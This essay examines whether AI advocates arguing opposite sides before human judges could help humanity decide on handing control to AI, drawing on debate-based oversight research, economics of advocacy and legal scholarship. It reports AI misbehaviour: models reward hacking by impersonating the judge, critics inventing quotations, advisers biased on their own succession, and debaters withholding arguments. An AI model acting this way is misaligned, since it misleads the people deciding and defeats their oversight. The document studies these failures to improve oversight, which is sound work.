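# Opposed AI advocates in human deliberation over AI succession

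## What the proposal is and why anyone would need it

AI succession means AI systems replacing humans as the main holders of control over the future, whether or not humans survive. Some people who build AI expect it, and a few say they would welcome it. If humanity ever deliberates about succession, AI systems may be among the most capable advisers, but they may also have a stake in the answer. One proposal for dealing with that stake is modeled on a trial. Some AI systems would argue for succession, others would argue against it, and human judges would decide.

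### Succession with and without consent

Because the definition is based on control, it covers very different futures. AI systems might seize power against human resistance, or humans might die out and leave the machines running. People might also deliberately transfer control to AI systems, which is called a handover (some writers say "handoff"). Deliberation is useful mainly in this last case, where people decide whether to give up control.

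*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) distinguishes two views that outsiders tend to confuse. Both accept succession in the broad sense, but they differ over what happens to humans. Teslo uses "successionism" for the view that human extinction would be acceptable, even good, if something better followed, and cites an essay by Ginevra Lily Davis that describes humans as a "bootloader" for what comes next. She uses "handoverism" for the more common hope that humanity survives and entrusts its direction to AI. As an example, she cites the blogger Scott Alexander, who writes that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose the direction for itself and for humanity.

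The line between ordinary delegation and handover is harder to draw. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Types of handoff to AIs*, distinguishes handing off trust from handing off decisions. People hand off trust when they put AI systems in a position to ruin them and rely on the systems not to. They hand off decisions when the systems decide in practice, even if a human still formally approves them. His example comes from the forecasting scenario AI 2027. By July 2028, a human Oversight Committee formally remains in charge of an army of American superintelligences. The army negotiates a complex treaty with its Chinese counterpart, and the committee raises no objection, because each time it objected before, the system patiently explained why the members were wrong and they agreed.

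One reader replied to Kokotajlo that people will probably never make a decision that clearly feels like handing off trust. If so, there may never be an obvious time to hold a formal deliberation on succession. Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger who favours handing off, expects instead that even a slow, decentralised process would at some point need discrete acts, such as giving AI systems control over the legal system. Each seems right about a different half of Kokotajlo's distinction, because reliance can build up without a vote but someone usually has to grant legal authority. A procedure that ends in a verdict therefore suits transfers of authority better than it suits a gradual growth in reliance.

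### The dispute of 2026

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, because they could surpass people in virtue, intelligence and speed. (Forethought gives the author's name as Matthew Adelstein, a former visiting scholar there.) These systems would revise their own values through moral reflection, and he would not hand anything important to today's systems. He first wants strong evidence that the systems are not scheming. They should also have a real aptitude for philosophy, a willingness to keep changing their values, preferences stable enough to count as preferences, far more intelligence than people, and a record of good decisions at lower stakes, such as running a company. Before the final step, he wants a period in which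 people make high-stakes decisions "mostly in consultation with AI", and the question of the adviser's own interest would come up during that period.

In October Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard that the industry had settled into a "silent consensus" that machines will replace humans as the driving force of society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that he said people "share the intuition that it is inevitable" and urged his listeners to reject it. He did not accuse his colleagues of wanting this outcome. Ball's *The Silent Consensus* (2026), a text adapted from the talk, appeared on OpenAI's website in November with a note that his views are not necessarily the company's.

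The dispute then turned to Anthropic. On November 25, Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for human control in many public remarks, and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei replied the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender free will to AI systems, and reports that Axios stands by the story.

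Much of Amodei's reply concerned the difference between governing and doing a job. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that he opposes letting AI govern but has mixed views on letting it carry out whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while doing nothing different in their products.

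Readers of the same public record disagree about the denial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds it consistent with Amodei's earlier statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and points to more explicit remarks by other leaders of the company. The report about employees and Amodei's account of his own view could both be accurate.

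Leaders elsewhere have explicitly rejected handover. Castro reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", and Mills quotes Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, saying that "we should not be okay" with one. Mowshowitz lists the alignment researchers Jan Leike and Boaz Barak as opponents. Mowshowitz also opposes handover, but doubts that opposition means much without an alternative. The only plan he knows of that avoids handover without being at least as bad is not to build superintelligent AI. He thinks most companies have no better answer and are hoping one turns up.

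The people closest to the technology disagree less about what they say they want than about what they think will happen. Teslo describes an employee of a large AI lab who told her that permanent human disempowerment was not his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other once superintelligence arrives. According to Williams, Teslo has estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handover, though this is only one person's estimate. Williams also describes the idea as extremely unpopular with the general public. If both are roughly right, participants in a public deliberation would start with opinions that differ sharply from those of many experts they might call on.

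### The long reflection and its advisers

The idea that humanity should stop and think before an irreversible step predates this dispute. It was known as the long reflection by 2018, and the philosopher Toby Ord took it up in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. In a passage quoted at the start of *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay on Bentham's Bulldog's blog, Ord imagines a humanity that has secured its long-term potential and can take its time "to reflect upon what we truly desire". The reflection is the second of three phases in a strategy reproduced in the forum post *What is existential security*. Humanity first brings the risk of existential catastrophe down to a lasting low level, then reflects, then acts on the result. William MacAskill, another philosopher who developed the idea, has the reflection begin under similar conditions. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* quotes him describing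 a state in which such risks have fallen "to basically zero".

Proposed lengths vary widely. The encyclopedia entry *Long reflection* records "thousands or millions of years" from the writer Wei Dai and "perhaps" a million years from MacAskill. Capable AI might shorten this, since much of the work is reasoning and machines may reason fast. But Torges (2026) argues in *How long is the long reflection?* that AI "can speed up learning, but it cannot speed up becoming". On that view, a society could receive a thousand years' worth of arguments in a week and still need a long time to become one that had absorbed them.

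Whether to hand control to AI systems is an obvious question for such a reflection, at least if people could not take it back afterwards. The people reflecting would have good reasons to want AI help with it. Philosophers have worked on some of the underlying questions for whole careers without agreeing. Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of whether adding more happy lives always makes the world better, or only when those lives rise above some threshold of welfare. He thinks a civilisation that settled this wrongly could lose most of the value it might have had. He also expects rapid technological change to force many hard decisions quickly, so a real deliberation may get months rather than the ages that Ord and MacAskill imagined.

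Published designs for such help already exist. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2026), in *Design sketches for a more sensible world*, describe personal assistants that help people act on their long-term values, automated forecasting and scenario planning, and tools for reaching agreement in large groups. *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, on Ben Goldhaber's Substack, goes further and imagines a worldwide conversation about AI in which AI advisers tell the public about its benefits and risks. In this scenario, the advisers point out that most of their users stand to lose from an uncontrolled intelligence explosion. Users everywhere reach similar conclusions and know that others have too, and a supermajority forms that would halt the race to superintelligence.

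In that story, the author stipulates that the advisers reason correctly. People in an actual deliberation would have no such assurance, and they would have a particular reason to want one when the question is succession. An AI system that advises on whether AI systems should take control is advising on a transfer of power to itself or to other AI systems. It may therefore have a stake in the answer, and most of us would discount a surveyor's report on a house if the surveyor were selling it.

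It may also have no interest in the case, or lean the other way. A company that trains its model to support human oversight could end up with an adviser that undersells the case for succession. Either lean would be hard to detect for anyone who knows little enough to need the advice. Having a human make the final decision doesn't help. Another reader of *Types of handoff to AIs* suggested the term "epistemic handoff" for cases like a president who makes every decision personally but relies on briefings written by an AI system. The reader thought this looked a lot like handing off decisions in disguise. If so, humanity would already be handing over a good deal of control if it asked a single AI system whether to do so and believed the answer.

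### The procedure

The proposal is to use debate, or something close to it, on the question of AI succession. In a debate, two AI systems argue opposing answers before a judge, here a human, who picks one. Each system is an advocate, which means it argues the side it has been given, whatever its opinion would be if asked. In consultancy, a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge may question it. Researchers use consultancy mostly as a point of comparison for debate.

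Suppose a national assembly wants to deliberate on giving AI systems control over the legal system, the step that Bentham's Bulldog singles out. The assembly, or a body it appoints, would first define the question. "Should AI succeed humanity?" is too vague to debate. A usable version would specify which courts and powers are at issue, which AI systems would receive them, from what date, and whether people could take the powers back.

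The organisers then assign the sides, perhaps by drawing lots so that no system chooses its own. They also have to decide where the advocates come from, because two copies of one model are a different pair of opponents from two models built by rival companies, even if the transcripts look much the same.

Next the advocates exchange arguments. Each might file an opening statement, answer the other's and respond to questions from the judges. This exchange should give debate its advantage over consultancy. A consultant who leaves out an awkward fact may get away with it, but in a debate the opponent has a reason to point out the omission, since doing so could help them win. A judge who could never have found the fact alone may then be able to see why it matters. The advantage is lost if neither advocate wants to raise the fact, as might happen if both favoured the same outcome whichever of them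 won.

The judges then decide. They could be a few specialists, a jury of ordinary citizens or, if the transcript is published, the whole electorate. Their verdict can be binding, or it can be advisory, in which case the assembly may ignore it. After a binding rejection, the assembly can put the question again in ten years with better evidence, but if the judges approve a transfer that people cannot reverse, there may be no second hearing, and the effects of any fault in the procedure become permanent. That is a reason to start with advisory verdicts, whatever one thinks of the advocates.

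As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published trial of this procedure on the question of succession. The closest is an AI Roundtable session on Opper's website, in which four AI models discussed whether humanity should hand all major political and economic decisions to AI systems within twenty years. The session differs from the proposal at nearly every step. The models were instructed to produce the strongest argument for each side, and they gave the verdict themselves, with no human judge. All four rejected the handover, citing the risks of authoritarianism and irreversibility. Their agreement would do little to reassure a listener worried about the advisers' interests, because the listener would have no opposing adviser to learn from.

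The evidence on the proposal is indirect. It comes from debates between AI systems on other subjects, from what lawyers and economists know about partisan advocacy, and from tests of how current models behave when their own interests might be involved. Experimenters can usually score a debate because they know the right answer and the judge does not, but nobody knows the right answer about AI succession.

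## How a contest between two advocates is meant to bring out the truth

Debate between AI systems began as a training method. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced it as a way to supervise systems on tasks too hard for a person to check. A very capable system may give an answer with a flaw that the person asking cannot see, so the paper proposed rewarding a second, equally capable system for pointing the flaw out.

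### The debate game

Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, see the same question. Each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "choose whoever told you the most useful true thing". Each system is trained to win as often as it can. The game is zero-sum, meaning one wins exactly when the other loses, so neither gains by letting the other's mistakes pass.

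Irving and colleagues use the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob, until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side has no argument left that could change the judge's mind. By then, the broad question of where to go has narrowed to a small one about the passport office, which the judge can settle.

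Unlike in an ordinary discussion of holidays, the judge never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers, and Alice loses if she changes her answer to Hawaii halfway through, because she has given up on Alaska. A single line of argument is enough only if both players are strong. In that case, Alice would have used a better objection to Bali if she had one, so the judge can treat the one she chose as the best available.

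The scheme depends on Irving and colleagues' stated premise that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend a false answer against every attack, while the opponent needs only one attack to succeed. Irving and colleagues regard this as an empirical claim, which could be true for some judges and questions but not others. They worry in particular about a judge who already believes the lie, since the honest reply may rest on premises that the judge rejects. That worry applies to succession, because many people would already have firm opinions about it.

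### How a short debate can settle a long question

Irving and colleagues supported their proposal with a result from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a program whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They then worked out which questions this judge could answer correctly with different kinds of help.

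On its own, the judge can answer only what it can calculate. With one adviser who supplies an answer and evidence, it can also deal with questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, as with a sudoku. Computer scientists call this class of problems NP. Adding an opponent lets the judge handle questions where the evidence is convincing only if nobody has a good reply to it. Further turns allow replies to those replies. If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, and both debaters play perfectly, the judge can get the right answer to any problem in a class called PSPACE. This class contains every problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes, and computer scientists believe it is far larger than NP.

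Counting prime numbers shows how the judge can check a total with little effort. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below some thirty-digit number, which is far too many for the judge to count. Bob says her total is wrong, so Alice has to say how many of the primes lie in the lower half of the range and how many in the upper half. If the total is wrong, at least one of these figures must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then divides that half in the same way. After about a hundred rounds only one number remains, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge needs only some addition and this one easy test to expose a false total.

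The proof assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. In the example, Bob has to know which half Alice has miscounted, and the proof assumes that he does. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy and do not expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

They also ran a small experiment with MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The judge was a program that saw only a few pixels of each image. Two debaters saw the whole image, claimed different digits and took turns revealing pixels. The judge identified the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time from six random pixels. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest one won on 88.9 per cent of images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2 and 85.2 per cent.

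This was a toy problem even in 2018, and neither debater could fake a pixel. The liar in those games also had to name its false digit at the start. When it could instead win with any wrong digit the judge picked, the honest side's success fell to 74.4 per cent with six pixels and 59.7 per cent with four. An advocate for succession would have similar freedom if it could switch between defending a permanent transfer and a revocable trial whenever an objection came up.

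Debates between people were harder to control. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes experiments their team ran at OpenAI in 2019 with tricky physics puzzles. One puzzle was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a worse one. The dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended not to understand them and steered the conversation back to their strongest points. The debates did not work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them.

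The team responded by making the debaters choose one disputed claim and spend the next round on it alone. Dishonest debaters then used vague wording and later claimed to have meant whatever suited them. To stop this, the team added a form of cross-examination in which a debater can question a copy of its opponent from the moment the opponent made a statement. The copy does not know how the argument continued, so it cannot tailor its answer. The team could only approximate this rule with human debaters, for example by having them work in pairs, but AI advocates could follow it exactly because software can be copied.

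### What rivals reveal about each other

Economists had already studied a simpler contest, in which interested parties can withhold evidence but cannot forge it. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the common belief that competition between such parties brings out all the relevant facts, and found that this depends partly on the decision-maker. A shrewd decision-maker who knows what the parties want and what evidence might exist may not need competition, because they can draw conclusions from what the parties leave out. For a less shrewd or less informed decision-maker, competition is not enough in general. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the need to be shrewd or well informed.

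Suppose an assembly is deciding whether AI systems should run the courts, and auditors have written three reports on a pilot scheme. In the first, they found that the systems made fewer errors than human judges. In the second, they found that people without lawyers did worse under the scheme, and in the third, that officials had trouble reversing mistaken rulings. The assembly starts with even odds that the transfer is a good idea. The favourable report should double those odds, and each unfavourable report should halve them. Anyone who read all three would reach odds of one to two, a probability of one third, and would vote no.

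An adviser who wants the transfer shows the assembly only the favourable report. A trusting assembly moves to odds of two to one, a probability of two thirds, and votes yes. A suspicious assembly that knows about all three reports would ask for the other two and take a refusal as a sign that they were unfavourable, so it would reach the right answer without a second adviser. If an opponent who wants a no vote has the same three reports, it publishes the two that the adviser held back, and even the trusting assembly ends up at a probability of one third.

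The economists Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise the condition behind this result: whatever the truth turns out to be, at least one party must want it known. That party must also have the evidence and be able to prove it is genuine. If the opponent in the example has never seen the report on reversals, the assembly ends up at even odds. If either side could have invented the reports, the assembly has little basis for choosing between their contradictory stories. If both advisers would rather keep one of the reports quiet, however the vote goes, neither will publish it.

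Proof may be the hardest of these conditions to meet when the subject is succession. Advocates could produce documents about test results, past conduct or the terms of a proposed transfer. But much of the dispute would be about how AI systems would behave after decades in control, which no document can show. Irving and colleagues similarly point out that people cannot usefully debate the result of a coin toss if nobody ever reveals the coin.

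Adding an opponent can also do harm when evidence is expensive to present. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) models parties who hold different evidence and pay to disclose it, as a company in a lawsuit pays lawyers to sort through its files. Each party expects its rival's disclosures to move the decision-maker, on average, closer to what the party itself believes, so its own disclosure seems less worth the money. Each therefore discloses less than it would alone, and the decision-maker can be worse off with two parties than with one, even if the two parties want opposite decisions.

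The effect reverses if concealment costs money, for instance because of fines. More disclosure by one side then encourages the other to disclose more, and the decision-maker always gains from an extra party. This suggests the assembly should pay for the advocates' searches and penalise them for hiding what they find.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob had to know which half of Alice's count was wrong, but a real opponent may know only that the total is wrong. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that dishonest debaters can exploit this. They called the result an obfuscated argument, a long argument with a fatal error that neither debater can locate.

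An honest debater may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. One example involves RSA-2048, a very large number used as a challenge in cryptography. The honest debater can run a quick test showing that the number is composite, meaning that it is the product of smaller numbers, but the test does not reveal those numbers. The dishonest debater picks some value X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it, and therefore has none. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but cannot say which without factoring the number. The dishonest debater can likewise claim that the honest debater's proof contains a mistake that is hard to locate.

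Barnes and Christiano did not think this trick would fool a judge for long, since the honest debater could explain why factoring is hard. They were more troubled by how easily the method carried over to ordinary subjects. A dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that sounds reasonable and has about a 50% chance of being true even if the debater's answer is wrong. The debater then supports that claim with another of the same kind, and so on. After enough steps, the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated false assumptions from which almost anything follows. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could build such arguments for every physics question they were studying.

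Random spot checks are effective only against arguments that can't fail without many errors. If an argument has a thousand steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks fifty at random has a 5 per cent chance of finding the error. If a hundred steps were wrong, the same fifty checks would have a more than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one.

A case for giving AI systems control of the courts could easily run to hundreds of steps about training, testing, security and incentives. The opposing advocate might have good general reasons to distrust the conclusion but be unable to name the faulty step. The advocate in favour would then win if the rules treat an unrefuted argument as sound. The judges could not distrust arguments just for being long, because an honest case might be just as long. One side would say that a serious error was unlikely, the other would say that it was likely, and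 nothing in the transcript would show which was right.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) change the rules so that the opponent no longer has to find the error. One system, the prover, gives an answer and breaks the case for it into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, says how probable it is that each claim is true. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it thinks is wrong and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. That claim becomes the subject of the next round, and this repeats until the remaining claim is simple enough for a person to judge. The prover earns points for correctly identifying an error in the estimator's probabilities, with more for larger errors, and the estimator loses the same number.

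Suppose a dishonest prover offers twenty claims, exactly one of them false, and neither system knows which. The estimator can give each claim a probability of 95 per cent and still maintain that the argument as a whole fails. If the prover picks a claim to dispute, it will probably pick a true one, and 95 per cent is only slightly too low for a true claim. The prover gains very little, and the estimator has expressed exactly what it knows. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can hold its own in this way, on average, against any dishonest prover with computing effort comparable to the prover's. (The main theorem in an earlier version contained an error, which three of the co-authors found and corrected; the corrected paper dates from July 2026.)

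An honest prover must be able to answer the smaller claims correctly, and its argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts cannot add up to a large doubt about the whole. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number, ρ. If each claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong. In their example, two thirds of studies have found a drug to be effective. For the conclusion that most studies support the drug, ρ is 4, so if each study has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that the majority is on the other side is at most 20 per cent. For a chain of twenty steps that must all hold, ρ is 20, and the same 5 per cent doubt about each step could, in the worst case, make the argument certain to fail.

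Fragile arguments also slow training. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ<sup>d</sup>, where d is the number of levels in the argument. With three levels, the drug example needs around 64 debates and the chain needs around 8,000.

An honest prover whose only arguments are unstable will therefore tend to lose even when it is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this, since their protocol cannot distinguish true conclusions from false ones when the supporting argument is unstable. The organisers of a debate on succession would have to decide which side to make the prover. If they chose the advocate for a transfer, a correct but unstable case would tend to fail and humans would keep control. That mistake would be easier to reverse than a wrongful transfer.

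The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, and it relies on people judging the final claims correctly. An average guarantee is useful in training, where a system takes part in thousands of debates and occasional mistakes have little overall effect. It is much less reassuring for an assembly that plans to vote once on a permanent transfer.

### What happened when researchers trained on debate

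These theoretical results describe how debaters would behave if they played well. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, August 2026) reports what a model learned from debate training. The paper is about reward hacking, a common problem in training with an AI judge, in which the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task well.

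One model solved competition-style mathematics problems, and a weaker model judged whether the answers were right. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate version, the solver model also played a critic, whose reward rose as the solver's fell. The researchers knew the true answers but used them only to measure the results.

Without a critic, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then declined, although the judge's scores kept rising. With a critic, it reached 74.7 per cent and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers gave 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap. The gain at the peak is small, and Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy held up, because on a task with no known answers nobody could tell when to stop training. Less than a third of the way through training, the model without a critic was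 also using a blatant trick, impersonating the judge or a critic in about 90 per cent of its solutions.

The critic's behaviour was less encouraging. It learned to point out steps that the solver had skipped, but it also quibbled over the wording of the problems. In one version, the researchers instructed it to confirm correct solutions, but it ended up attacking them because attacks earned the reward. In early runs without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at great length, so the researchers had to limit it to 150 words. When they weakened the judge further, the critic invented quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the question, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable.

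In a blog post with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the ideal critic to a "highly motivated defense attorney" who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. They don't mind if the critic lies, provided that the solver learns to give correct answers, since developers would keep only the solver's first answer. An assembly deliberating on succession could not discard the rest of the debate, because its members would have to decide by reading the exchange, including any invented quotations.

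Mathematics also has definite answers. Kenton and colleagues warn that on subjective questions a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from merely plausible reasoning. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, was similarly cautious in a 2025 sketch of how a developer might use debate to argue that a system is safe. The sketch covers research questions but excludes those involving value judgements. It also requires evidence that the debaters are not deliberately avoiding winning strategies, for example by withholding good counterarguments they don't want people to know about. The institute said that nobody yet knew how to get such evidence reliably, and in a debate over succession the withheld arguments could be the ones judges most need to hear.

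### Competing or cooperating

Some researchers think the competition itself causes the trouble. In *Towards Scalable Oversight with Collaborative Multi-Agent Debate in Error Detection*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models look for errors in answers written by GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. One model from each pair also acted as the judge. The debaters argued for opposite verdicts in the competitive version and tried to fill the gaps in each other's reasoning in the collaborative one. Chen and colleagues scored the results out of 100 with a measure that penalises missed errors more than false alarms.

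GPT-4o mini scored 82.2 when it worked alone. When it debated Llama 3.1 70B competitively and also served as the judge, the score fell to 57.3, while collaboration raised it to 86.3. With DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoner, as the other debater, the score was 24.9 under competition and about 82 under collaboration. Competing debaters misrepresented the task, made overconfident claims and drew attention to side issues. However, the results depended heavily on the judge. When Llama judged, the competitive debate between Llama and GPT-4o mini scored 80.2, only slightly below what either model achieved alone.

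These results look worse for competition than DeepMind's, but differences between the experiments could explain much of the gap. Chen and colleagues instructed ready-made models to debate rather than training them to do it. Their judge was the same model as one of the debaters, so it probably got less new information from the debate than a judge facing two better-informed advocates would. Both teams found, however, that debaters bluff when it works.

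Chen and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that if debaters will say anything to win, a judge can do no better than ignore the debate and rely on the reasoning each side gave beforehand. Milgrom and Roberts reach a more hopeful conclusion because the parties in their model cannot forge evidence. The value of a competitive debate on succession would therefore depend heavily on how much of the evidence the judges could check.

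Collaboration works only if the debaters want to find the truth. People would appoint opposing advocates on succession because they doubted that their advisers wanted this, and two advisers who both favoured a transfer could easily cooperate in recommending it. But an assembly could still require advocates who were trying to beat each other to follow some of the collaborative version's rules. These rules made debaters quote their sources, look for a possible weakness in their own claims, and state how confident they were. The system also checked that each quotation matched the original text.

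## Advocates who argue the side they are given

In Irving and colleagues' debate game, the players choose which answers to defend, but in the procedure for succession the organisers assign the sides.

Assigning sides guarantees that the judges hear a case for each answer, even if every available system prefers the same one. But it also removes a safeguard. A skilled advocate who can choose a side has a reason to pick the true answer, because the truth should be easier to defend. An advocate assigned a side by lot may have to make a false answer look true. Courts accept the same tradeoff, and lawyers have long defended it.

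### Why courts want partisans

In a 1958 report on the professional responsibility of lawyers, Lon Fuller and John Randall justified partisan argument as a remedy for a failing in listeners. *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, a 1975 article by the legal scholar Mirjan Damaska, quotes Fuller's description of this failing as the tendency "to judge too swiftly in terms of the familiar". Someone who hears a single orderly account fits it to a pattern they already know and stops looking. Hearing two opposed accounts makes it harder to settle on a conclusion early.

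Damaska explains how the failing arises in continental European courts, where the judge questions the witnesses. To ask sensible questions, the judge needs to read a file summarising what the witnesses are likely to say, and so begins with a rough theory of the case. The theory shapes the questions, and the judge takes in answers that fit it more readily than answers that don't. In an Anglo-American court the parties question the witnesses, so the judge can wait much longer before forming a theory.

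A single AI adviser preparing a neutral report on succession would be in much the same position as the continental judge. It would need an early idea of whether the problem was mainly about, say, error rates or political rights, and that idea would affect what it looked up.

Damaska also describes the drawbacks of partisanship. Lawyers rehearse their witnesses, who may come to remember what the lawyer hoped for. A good cross-examiner can make a truthful witness look unreliable. Judges who are confined to listening may never get to ask the question they need answered. A relevant fact can stay out of court because one or both parties want it out.

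### Paying for both halves of a search

Economists give a separate reason for hiring partisans, which concerns finding evidence. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) considers a decision-maker who cannot verify how hard an investigator has looked or what they have found. The decision is public, so the decision-maker ties the investigator's pay to it. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates the model in a form simple enough to work through.

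Suppose an assembly can transfer its courts' powers to AI systems, remove AI from the courts altogether, or leave things as they are. There may be strong evidence for a transfer, and there may be strong evidence for removal. A search for either kind takes one unit of effort and has a 40 per cent chance of success. If only one kind turns up, the assembly makes the change it supports. If both turn up, they cancel out and the assembly changes nothing, as it would if neither had.

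The assembly could hire one investigator and pay her a bonus whenever it makes a change. If she searches on one side only, she has a 40 per cent chance of the bonus. If she searches on both, she gets it only when exactly one search succeeds, and the chance of that is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 48 per cent. The second search costs her one unit and improves her chances by only 8 percentage points, so she will do it only for a bonus of at least 1 ÷ 0.08, or 12.5 units. At that minimum, she earns an average of 6 units for work that costs her 2. This assumes she has to plan both searches in advance. If she could see the result of the first, she would skip the second whenever the first found something.

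The assembly could instead hire two advocates and pay each a bonus only when their own option wins. An advocate wins when their search succeeds and the other's fails, which has a chance of 0.4 × 0.6, or 24 per cent. An advocate who doesn't search can't win, so a bonus of 1 ÷ 0.24, or about 4.2 units, is enough to cover the cost of searching. Each advocate earns 1 unit on average, so the assembly pays 2 on average, which equals the cost of the two searches.

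| Chance that a search succeeds | Bonus needed for one investigator | Bonus needed for each of two advocates |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| 40 per cent | 12.5 | 4.2 |
| 50 per cent | no bonus is enough | 4.0 |

At 50 per cent, a second search doesn't alter the lone investigator's chance of a change, so she has no reason to do it. Above 50 per cent, it lowers that chance. Paying her for leaving things alone doesn't help either, because she could collect that money without searching.

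For an AI advocate, the bonus would be reward in training, and the effort might be computing time. The argument is weaker for software in one respect, because an assembly could record every query an AI system runs and every document it opens, and reward thorough work directly. But the assembly would find it much harder to tell whether the system had tried to think of objections, and much of the useful evidence on a subject like succession may consist of arguments.

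Beniers and colleagues add that timing affects the advocates' motivation. If evidence for a transfer turns up early, the best result left for the advocate for removal is a draw, which leaves things as they are. That advocate will stop searching unless a draw also earns a bonus. They suggest having the two sides search in turn, which takes longer but lets the assembly set the second advocate's bonus after seeing what the first has found. The assembly can then pay for a draw if there is something to rebut and for a win if there isn't. Governments already make budgets roughly this way, with ministries making the case for spending before the finance ministry looks for cuts.

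When the vote is a plain yes or no, the assembly has another reason to have the advocates take turns. If it intends to keep human control unless it is shown a good reason not to, it can start with the case for a transfer, and it needs to search for arguments on the other side only if that case turns out to be worth answering.

Two advocates may still find no more evidence than one would if they search the same source. In Kim's model of litigation, both parties draw on the same source and would find the same piece of evidence, and in equilibrium only one of them searches. Two AI systems with similar training and the same document archive come close to this situation, which is a reason to give each advocate some sources of its own.

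### Experiments with students as judges and lawyers

The psychologists John Thibaut and Allan Lind and the law professor Laurens Walker tested Fuller's claim in a 1972 experiment, which Damaska describes in detail. They wrote fifty short statements of fact about a tavern brawl in which a man who had been attacked struck back. Half of the statements suggested that he had acted in lawful self-defence and half that he had not. College students served as judges, and the experimenters led half of them to expect that the man was guilty.

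In the adversary version, one student sat at a table marked "prosecution" and read out the 25 damaging statements, while another sat at a table marked "defense" and read out the 25 favourable ones. In the non-adversary version, one person read all fifty, still in two groups. The format made no significant difference to the verdicts of judges with no prior expectation. Judges who expected guilt were significantly more likely to find the man guilty when one person read all the statements. The gap between the two formats was widest halfway through, when these judges had heard only the damaging statements. Judges in the adversary version apparently held back because they knew someone else had yet to speak.

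Damaska accepts the result but doubts that it shows much about finding the truth. The experimenters presented every statement as fact, so the judges did not examine evidence, and the exercise resembled closing speeches more than a trial. The case also had no correct verdict, so the judges who followed their expectation of guilt may have been right and those who resisted it wrong.

That objection matters less in a debate on succession, where there is also no correct answer to check verdicts against. If judges arrive with firm opinions, a format that delays their verdict until they have heard the other side is useful. However, the experimenters planted an expectation in only one direction, and a few minutes of suggestion in a laboratory creates a much weaker bias than a lifelong conviction about who should run the world.

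The same team studied the lawyers the following year. In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973), 104 first-year law students acted as attorneys in a similar case. They bought facts from the experimenter, with each new fact costing more than the last, and then chose which to pass on to the court. Half were partisans, whose pay depended partly on winning. The others were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision, and their pay did not depend on the result. The experimenters also varied the share of available facts that favoured each attorney's side, setting it at 25, 50 or 75 per cent.

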